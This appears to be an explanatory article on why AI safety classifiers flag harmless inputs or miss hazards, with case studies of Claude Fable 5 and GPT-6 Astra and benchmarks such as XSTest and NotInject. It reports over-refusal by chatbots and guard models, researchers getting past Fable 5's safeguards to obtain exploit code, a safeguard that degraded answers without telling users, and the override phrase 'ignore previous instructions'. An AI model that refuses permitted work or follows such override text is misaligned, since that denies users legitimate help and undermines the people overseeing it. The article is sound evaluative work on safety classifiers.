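# Non-target inputs that trigger or evade safety classifiers, and how to document and correct for them

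## What a safety classifier measures and what counts as a non-target input

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a text, an image or a conversation for a defined hazard and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check the chatbot's inputs, its outputs, or both, to stop threats, instructions for weapons and other content that their policies forbid. Some classifiers are small statistical models. Others, usually called guard models, are language models trained to judge another model's inputs or outputs.

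A safety classifier measures harm only indirectly. It computes a number from features of the input, and the developer hopes that the number rises when the hazard is present, but other things can raise or lower it too. A homework question about how anthrax toxin enters a cell shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help making a weapon, and a threat can consist entirely of polite words. Classifiers therefore flag some harmless inputs and miss some real hazards. Laboratory medicine has dealt with the same two kinds of error for decades and has more exact terms for them than AI research does.

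### From input to action

OpenAI offers other companies a free classifier for text and images. Its guide to the classifier, *Moderation*, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The classifier returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and less than 0.003 for everything else. The violence score is high enough to raise a flag in its category, but the graphic violence score is not.

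At this point nothing has happened to the image. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so one company might block the image while another sends it to a human moderator. Anthropic links its classifiers more directly to an action. *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with the policy area (cyber, for instance) and a short explanation. Depending on the category and the customer's settings, a less capable model may then answer instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. A flag can also lead only to a further check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first classifier that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one that uses more, and a flag from the first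 stage alone does not block anything.

Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the second classifier, on its own, would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This sets the flag rate on ordinary traffic but doesn't show how many hazards get through, which the team studied separately by paying people to attack the system. Developers sometimes knowingly choose a threshold that blocks harmless requests, as a safety margin.

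A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from a safety classifier or from the chatbot, which is also trained to decline some requests. A developer can tell them apart by the form of the response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention carries the "refusal" marker, a request that fails input checks returns an error code, and a refusal the model writes arrives as ordinary text. Only the first is relevant to the classifier's accuracy. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that published safety results usually add the classifier's blocks to the model's refusals, although separating them takes no extra work because a block replaces the model's reply and no prompt can count under both.

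### Targets and the inputs outside them

A classifier's target is the hazard as its written policy defines it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a one-line example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also defines boundary cases. Sex education falls outside the sexual category, and hateful content aimed at chess players counts as harassment because the hate category covers only protected groups.

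The flag on the war film frame is correct because the frame plainly fits OpenAI's violence category, which covers any "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury". The flag would still be useless to a film archive, which needs a classifier with a different target, not a more accurate one for the same target.

A non-target input is an input, or part of one, that lies outside the target as defined or outside the forms in which the classifier learned it. The second case arises because training exposes a classifier to hazards in particular languages, formats and styles. A hazard in another form may resemble nothing in the training data, even though the policy covers it.

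The simplest of the three kinds of error is the false alarm, a flag on an input that does not contain the target. For example, OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content, as when the chatbot names a weapon while declining to help with it.

A classifier can also miss a hazard. For example, OpenAI's harassment categories accept only text, so a screenshot of an abusive message sent without text gets a score of 0 in them. This is a coverage gap, because OpenAI left images out of those categories by design. If someone typed the same abuse and the classifier scored it too low, that would be a false negative. The two problems need different fixes, since retraining on more text doesn't help a classifier that never receives the image.

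The last case is masking, in which harmless content hides a hazard in the same input. For example, a classifier might flag a threatening sentence when given it alone, but pass a forty-page transcript of a council meeting that contains the same sentence. The classifier can recognise the threat but misses it in the transcript because of the harmless text around it.

AI papers mostly call a classifier's false alarm an "over-refusal", "over-defense" or a "false positive". Anthropic defines over-refusals as harmless content that a classifier incorrectly flags as harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same term for the errors of a guard model that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set of innocent questions in alarming language. The term "over-refusal" can be confusing because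 it also describes a chatbot that declines too many requests without any classifier in front of it.

### The laboratory vocabulary

None of those terms identifies what in the input caused the error. Clinical chemists call such a cause an interferent. Under the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) guideline *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (2022), an interferent may raise a result, lower it or leave it unchanged. For classifiers, the word means a non-target feature that measurably raises or lowers the result. The usual test compares samples with and without the suspect substance. CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry* notes that no practical strategy will find every interferent.

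Cross-reactivity is one cause of interference. Many urine drug screens are immunoassays, which use an antibody that binds to the drug. The antibody may also bind to molecules of similar shape, so an unrelated medicine can produce a positive result. *Using molecular similarity to highlight the challenges* describes both this and the opposite failure, in which a screen for a class of drugs misses some of its members. For example, a screen for benzodiazepines may miss one of them, clonazepam. The corresponding term for classifiers is cross-sensitivity, a tendency to respond to something other than the target.

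The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines a *matrix effect* as the combined effect on a measurement of everything in a sample other than the substance being measured. If chemists can identify the specific component causing the effect, they call it an interference. The lowering of the council transcript's score would count as a matrix effect until someone worked out whether the transcript's length, its formal tone or something else was causing it.

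In *Immunalysis tapentadol assay reformulation resolves tramadol interference*, Adegoke, Jackson and colleagues (2025) traced an interferent in their Salt Lake City laboratory's urine screen for tapentadol, a painkiller. Throughout 2023, more than 70% of the positive screens turned out to be false when retested by mass spectrometry, a slower method that identifies the molecule itself. The team examined 28 of the false positives, and all contained tramadol, a related and more commonly prescribed painkiller.

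The kit's package insert listed a cross-reactivity of 0.3% for tramadol at 60,000 nanograms per millilitre. At that concentration, tramadol would add 180 to the reading, just under the screen's cutoff of 200. This did not fully explain the false positives, because 17 of the 28 samples contained less than 60,000 of tramadol and one contained under 7,000. Either the insert was wrong or other substances were contributing. To check, the team prepared synthetic urine with tapentadol below the cutoff. It screened negative, then positive after they added tramadol at any of three concentrations. A reformulated kit correctly returned negative results for all 28 patient samples. In routine use afterwards, the false-positive rate fell by 34%, a much smaller improvement than the results on those samples might suggest.

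### Where the comparison fails

No test can settle whether an input is hate speech the way mass spectrometry can settle whether a sample contains tapentadol. People who agree on what an input says may still disagree about whether it belongs to the target category. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports an example from Qwen Guard, an Alibaba guard model that sorts inputs into safe, unsafe and controversial. From the same outputs, the model's detection rate for unsafe content was 84% when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 47% when it counted as safe. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, describes a related problem with comparing guard models that use different lists of categories. A flag for a privacy violation can be correct under one model's policy and a false alarm under another's.

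Targets also reflect the interests of whoever writes them, and they change over time. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic sees an advantage in developers being able to quickly adapt the written principles behind its classifiers to cover new attacks. That seems reasonable, but each revision makes older measurements of error harder to interpret.

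The comparison with drug screening works better for false alarms than for missed hazards, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can reword the request, whereas tramadol does not change its structure when a manufacturer reformulates a test kit. Anthropic charges for certain refused requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Laboratories face a milder form of this problem. *Residents' Knowledge regarding Recreational Drug Screening Immunoassays at a Swiss Hospital Group* discusses the deliberate dilution of urine samples, which laboratories can detect from a low creatinine level. People with harmless requests, such as pupils asking about homework, do not reword them to trigger the classifier, so last month's false-alarm rate is a fair guide to next month's as long as the classifier, the policy and the traffic stay the same. Last month's miss rate is a weaker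 guide when some of the people sending hazardous requests are learning from their failures.

### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how a classifier performs on a body of traffic:

- Sensitivity = flagged hazards ÷ all hazards. AI papers usually call it recall.
- Specificity = unflagged harmless inputs ÷ all harmless inputs. One minus specificity is the false-alarm rate.
- Prevalence = hazards ÷ all inputs.
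- Precision = flagged hazards ÷ all flags.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

When hazards are rare, the false-alarm term dominates the denominator even if the false-alarm rate looks tiny. Take a million requests with invented but not absurd numbers:

| Kind of request | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
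|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Biology homework | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Other harmless requests | 989,900 | 0.05% | about 495 |

The classifier raises about 2,590 flags, of which 95 are correct, a precision of under 4%. Yet the overall false-alarm rate is only 0.25%, which would look excellent in a results table. Homework requests make up 1% of the traffic but cause about 80% of the false alarms. If the classifier treated them like any other harmless request, false alarms would drop to about 500 and precision would rise to 16%, whereas perfect sensitivity would add only five correct flags.

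Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, isn't useful here because it is 99.75% for this classifier and 99.99% for one that never flags anything. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes that accuracy can stay high despite substantial missed risk when harmless cases dominate.

Real classifiers can perform better or worse than the one in the example. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of all production traffic, a fifth of the rate in the example. That system cannot have a homework problem as large as the example's, where flagged homework alone is 0.2% of traffic (20% of 1%), but it could have a smaller one. A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) is much worse than the example. At a threshold that catches 80% of attacks, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless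 cases and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. With attacks at 2% of the traffic, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

Published precision figures rarely carry over from one setting to another. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, and 69% of the samples Qwen Guard flagged were unsafe. These results imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. If it flagged safe and unsafe inputs at the same rates in traffic where 1% of inputs are unsafe, its precision would fall to about 2%. The rates might not hold, because all the safe samples came from one collection of web text built for research on toxic language, and ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify. *Baszta* cites precision figures ranging from 11.4% to 77.7% for three guard models on real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs are harmful.

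Two recent papers account for this when reporting their results. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial classifier in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), recalculates precision for traffic with 1%, 5% and 10% harmful content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's Gemini models, addresses the homework problem more directly by giving one false-positive rate for random traffic and another for "overtriggering" inputs.

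## How the boundary is set, and why some false alarms are intended

A safety classifier's boundary separates the inputs it flags from the inputs it lets through. Developers set it in four steps: they write a policy, gather examples labelled according to that policy, train the classifier on the examples, and choose the score at which it flags an input. Any of these steps can introduce errors, and a person whose request is wrongly blocked can't tell which step caused the error.

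### Policy, labels, training, threshold

Suppose a biology classifier flags a question about how long norovirus survives on a kitchen worktop. The policy might forbid all questions about how pathogens persist outside the body, in which case the classifier is working correctly and only a change in policy would prevent the flag. Or the policy might allow questions about food hygiene, but the labellers marked similar training examples as hazardous. The labels could also be correct but the examples poorly selected. If almost every example that names a virus is hazardous, the classifier may learn to react to the names. Finally, the classifier may have given the question only a modest score, but the developer set the threshold low enough to flag it.

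Missed hazards can arise at the same points. A policy that lists only known pathogens does not cover an engineered one. Labellers without laboratory training may mark a dangerous protocol as harmless, and the classifier learns the mistake. If the training examples are all in English, the classifier is less likely to recognize the same requests in Polish. A high threshold lets through hazards that the classifier scored as moderately suspicious.

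The threshold is the easiest of these to change, because changing it requires no new data or training. But moving it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the norovirus question scores higher than a disguised request for help with a weapon, any threshold low enough to flag the request will also flag the question. To separate the two, the developer has to go back to an earlier step.

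### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an input contains the hazard, C_alarm the cost of flagging a harmless input, and C_miss the cost of letting a hazard through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the input then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

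p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the classifier should flag an input when the probability that it is hazardous is at least 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Among inputs right at the lower threshold, 1,000 are harmless for every hazardous one. A developer who judges a miss to be that much worse should still flag every input at or above the threshold, so the resulting false alarms are intended.

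The threshold depends heavily on how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm, and that ratio is very hard to estimate. At 100 to 1 the threshold is about 1%, and at 10,000 to 1 it is about 0.01%. The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. A fallback presumably inconveniences a user with a harmless request less than a refusal does. If it does a tenth as much harm, a ratio of 1,000 becomes 10,000 and the threshold drops tenfold, so a developer with a good fallback has reason to flag more requests. The ratio falls when people could get the same help elsewhere, because a miss then does less damage.

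The rule also works only if p is a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. OpenAI's classifier scored the war film frame 0.86 for violence, but that doesn't necessarily mean an 86% chance of violence. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 contain the hazard, and likewise for every other score.

Calibration can fail simply because hazards are rarer in use than in training. Suppose half the training examples are hazardous and the scores are calibrated on that mixture. The developer then deploys the classifier on traffic where one request in 10,000 is hazardous. Even if hazardous and harmless requests look exactly as they did in training, every score is now too high. The correction is to convert the score to odds and multiply:

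true odds = score odds × (odds of a hazard in traffic ÷ odds of a hazard in training)

A score of 0.5 now means a 0.01% probability that the request is hazardous. The cost rule's threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A developer who skipped the correction and flagged everything above a raw score of 0.001 would block requests with a chance of being hazardous as low as one in ten million.

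No such formula helps with hazards in forms missing from the training data, which can score near zero. Checking calibration at such low probabilities is also laborious. Among 10,000 inputs that each have a 0.1% probability of being hazardous, about ten will be hazards. If labellers find all ten but also mistake one harmless input in 200 for a hazard, they will report about 60, and the estimated probability will be six times the true one.

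Developers can avoid some of this by fixing the flag rate on ordinary traffic instead, as Cunningham and colleagues did. This method works if hazards score higher than harmless inputs, even if the scores are not probabilities. The drawback is that developers never have to state how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one hazard.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer choosing to raise false alarms. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic itself.

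Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Fable 5's classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Another safeguard, against help with building rival AI models, at first weakened answers without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later made it visible. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

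That figure counts sessions, not requests, and includes correct flags as well as false alarms. It also averages over users as different as a biologist, who would have met the fallback constantly, and a novelist, who might never have seen it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked".

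Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of queries about biological weapons. It said it expanded the block because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

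Harmful and beneficial biology can also be hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It called misuse in biology potentially "catastrophic", which implies that missing a case of misuse is worse than a false alarm, but it gave no ratio between the two harms.

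Users complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. SC Media quoted her and security researcher Matt Suiche, who said the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO magazine that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response and forensics work, according to a copy of the article on longform.social. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists more cases, including a user who could not get help editing a résumé for a security job and an immunologist who reported that the word "cancer" raised a flag.

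These anecdotes come from people with a reason to complain, and none includes a count of the requests that went through. But they are specific and come from people who know the field, and Anthropic did not dispute the general point, noting that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. Benchmark results provide separate evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own results, on one test of business workflows and another of ordinary computer use, include tasks on which Fable 5 scored zero because the safeguards intervened.

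### The safety margin and the July classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

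The same announcement describes Anthropic's safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though it thinks they are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches hazardous requests that the classifier scores somewhat too low. It also limits the damage when someone gets slightly past the boundary, because the requests just inside it are mostly low-risk.

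Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got no further than this band. Every model it tested, including several much less capable than Fable 5, could produce the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the cost rule alone gives little support for the July classifier, because a miss would have done little harm and the extra false alarms affected ordinary programmers. Anthropic had more than the rule to consider while both models were offline, but it does not say whether the government required the new classifier before lifting the controls.

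### Four categories of cyber use

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
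| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

Some of these distinctions are hard for any classifier to draw from the text of a request. Debugging malware is prohibited while reverse engineering it is benign, although both involve close study of the same code. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and the request may not show either. Whether a vulnerability counts as high-risk depends on what other companies' models can find, so the correct label for the same request can change.

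We can use the list to separate intended blocks from mistakes. When Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester, the classifier is applying the policy correctly. A block on someone scanning their employer's public servers is probably a false alarm that Anthropic chose to accept as part of the safety margin. But secure coding and incident response, the subjects of Suiche's and Lee's complaints, are both on the benign list. Unless those requests contained something else, the classifier misclassified them.

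The notice that users see doesn't distinguish these cases, and Anthropic's wording sometimes blurs them by describing any blocks of benign use as likely "false positives as part of the safety margin". If the margin includes whatever harmless requests the classifier flags, no false alarm can count as a mistake. Defining the margin by human judgement, independently of the classifier's score, would be more useful. A request would belong in the margin if an expert who read it saw a small but real chance of harm, which would exclude requests such as editing a résumé.

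Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A block on a harmless question can therefore look like a mistake when it was triggered by material the user never typed. This may have happened with Palmiotti's blog post, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

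### The revisions from August to November

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the set of written rules that defines its target, and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Its 7 August announcement says that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing across its products. People could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, by then to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

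The text of the announcement doesn't give a miss rate alongside the 85%. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The miss rate matters because the number of flags can fall for several reasons. A narrower policy removes flags that were correct under the old one, and better training removes mistakes. A higher threshold also removes false alarms, but it lets more hazards through. Anthropic attributes the drop to the narrower policy and better training, and its account of the work is consistent with that, but without a miss rate nobody outside the company can check how much protection it gave up, if any.

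It also isn't entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August announcement refers to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These two measures can differ a lot. If 1,000 fallbacks consisted of 700 harmless elementary questions and 300 research requests, cutting only the first group by 85% would leave 405 fallbacks, an overall fall of about 60%.

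The September release, Fable 5.1, also changed the cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change: Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. In the same announcement, Anthropic also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. That overstates the classifier's improvement, because the July categories were meant to block some of those vulnerability searches.

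In the Fable 5.1 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and that false positives were still lower than at Fable 5's launch. It defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", a stricter and more useful definition than the one in July. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at recognising plainly harmless requests.

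Customers had been pressing for these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively and would improve.

The latest version, Fable 5.2, followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. If blocks in other categories were negligible, those percentages imply that cyber requests accounted for roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust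 as before. Many queries in both fields still go to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and professionals can apply to verification programs for adjusted safeguards. Verification supplies information about the user that is missing from the request, which retraining cannot do.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, OpenAI announced that some false alarms would be intended. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, said the company expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI accepted that limiting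 Astra's cyber abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

Astra's safeguards target misuse by users, as Fable 5's do, and also unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. A separate set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions for such behaviour. A false alarm from these classifiers can interrupt hours of work, so it may be much more disruptive than a rerouted question. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, which reduces the disruption. If a developer is using Astra through the API, the task stops.

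OpenAI also varies the boundary by account, refusing a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. This follows from the cost rule, since the same words are more likely to be hazardous from some accounts than from others. But if OpenAI misjudges an account, it will wrongly decide many of its requests.

The announcement includes no false-alarm rate. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover the model's refusals of requests it should refuse, so they don't measure how often the classifiers will stop harmless work.

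## Why harmless inputs trigger safety classifiers

A wide safety margin explains why a classifier flags borderline requests, but when it flags someone editing a résumé, the cause is usually its training. In what researchers call shortcut learning, a classifier learns whatever features separate the hazardous examples from the harmless ones, including some that have little to do with the hazard.

### How a word becomes a shortcut

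Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless requests. The word "kill" occurs in 90 of the hazardous requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Many simple classifiers add up evidence from words on a log-odds scale, where zero means even odds and positive numbers point towards hazard. The word "kill" contributes

ln(90 ÷ 10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The classifier adds 2.2 to the log-odds of hazard for the word "kill". With no other evidence, that moves the probability of hazard from 50% to 90%. The classifier adds the same amount whether the word appears in a death threat or in a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

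Other words can lower the score. If "process" occurred in 10 hazardous examples and 90 harmless ones, it would subtract 2.2 and cancel out "kill". But the classifier can only learn this if the training set contains enough questions about computers. The nine-to-one ratio for "kill" also comes from the training set, and the ratio in real traffic can be different. On a programming website, almost everyone who types "kill" is asking about software.

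Guard models read whole sentences, so they could learn that "kill" means something different next to "process", but their training doesn't require it. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) points out that most guard models learn to predict a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and that any rule is good enough if it gets the verdict right on the training examples. In the example above, treating "kill" as unsafe is already right 90% of the time the word appears, which leaves only ten examples from which the model could learn otherwise.

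Lek and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by giving several guard models a prompt one piece at a time and recalculating the score after each piece. Many scores jumped from low to near certainty when a short fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, rather than rising gradually as evidence accumulated, as the researchers had expected. Moving that phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the classification.

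Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested a detector of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a chatbot's instructions with text such as "ignore previous instructions". After training the detector, they ran it on each entry in its vocabulary separately. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so the detector had learned to use any entry it flagged as a shortcut for recognizing attacks. This test finds single-word shortcuts, but not those that depend on a phrase, a format or a tone.

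Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with altered images that still look harmless to people.

### Words with a second meaning

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard test for this kind of false alarm, contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Four types use words with two senses ("execute a plan"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets (killing weeds) and harmless settings (stealing a car in a video game). Others ask for definitions, mention historical atrocities, or request private details about public figures and fictional characters. The last two types concern discrimination in which either the group or the discrimination is nonsense.

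A classifier that never flags anything would get a perfect score on these questions. Röttger and colleagues therefore added 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". To do well on both sets, a classifier has to respond to the difference between the harmless and unsafe versions.

The original results are about chatbots, not classifiers, and are now mainly of historical interest. Meta's Llama 2, with its original built-in instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It did worst on questions about harmless settings, fully refusing 24 of 25, even though it mostly recognised the setting. For example, when asked how to kill a person in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't help with killing, "whether in a video game or in real life".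 So not every refusal came from misunderstanding a word.

More recent results cover guard models. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tested ARBITER, a guard model that writes out the best harmless and the best harmful interpretation of a prompt before choosing between them. Its successor, LR-Guard, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, does the same without writing anything out. The papers also list results for two versions of Meta's Llama Guard:

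| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | Unsafe prompts missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| ARBITER | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3%) |
| LR-Guard | 10 (4%) | 9 (4.5%) |

The table's counts for the Llama Guards are derived from their published precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 has the fewest false alarms, but it misses a fifth of the unsafe prompts. ARBITER and LR-Guard differ by only two false alarms, too few to show that either is better. LR-Guard flagged 10 of 250 harmless prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 2% to 7%.

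These low rates don't carry over to other harmless prompts. The same version of LR-Guard flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, a more general safety data set, and ARBITER flagged 38%. Versions of the two classifiers trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 16% and 13%. The training data therefore accounts for much of the problem, either because the two data sets label similar prompts differently or they contain different kinds of prompts.

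Guard models also look worse on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard, an open guard model with the best XSTest score in their comparison, flagged 23% of PHTest's harmless prompts. Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 20%, and the smaller of two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 72%. Llama Guard 3 and 4 flagged 5% and 7%. Google's largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2%, but its XSTest score was so low that it probably missed most of the unsafe prompts.

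XSTest may have become too easy. Its prompts are single English sentences, and they have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on close imitations. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some chatbots could already answer nearly all the harmless questions properly by 2024. A guard model that does badly on XSTest clearly has trouble with words that have two meanings, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

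### Several suspicious words together

In the simple classifier, three words that each contribute 2.2 add up to 6.6, or odds of 729 to 1 in favour of hazard. Adding the contributions is reasonable only if each word is separate evidence. The words "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" often appear in attacks as one phrase, so a classifier that counts them separately counts the same evidence three times. A harmless sentence that contains all three can then get a very high score.

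Li and Liu built NotInject to measure how the number of suspicious words affects prompt injection detectors. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model filtered out irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. It checked the sentences for possible attacks, and people reviewed them.

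Li and Liu tested four open-source detectors on harmless sentences in 2024, and each detector flagged more than 40% of the sentences. ProtectAI's detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on eight newer or more general guard models in 2026. The table gives the share of harmless sentences that each one flagged, with the number of sentences in brackets:

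| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

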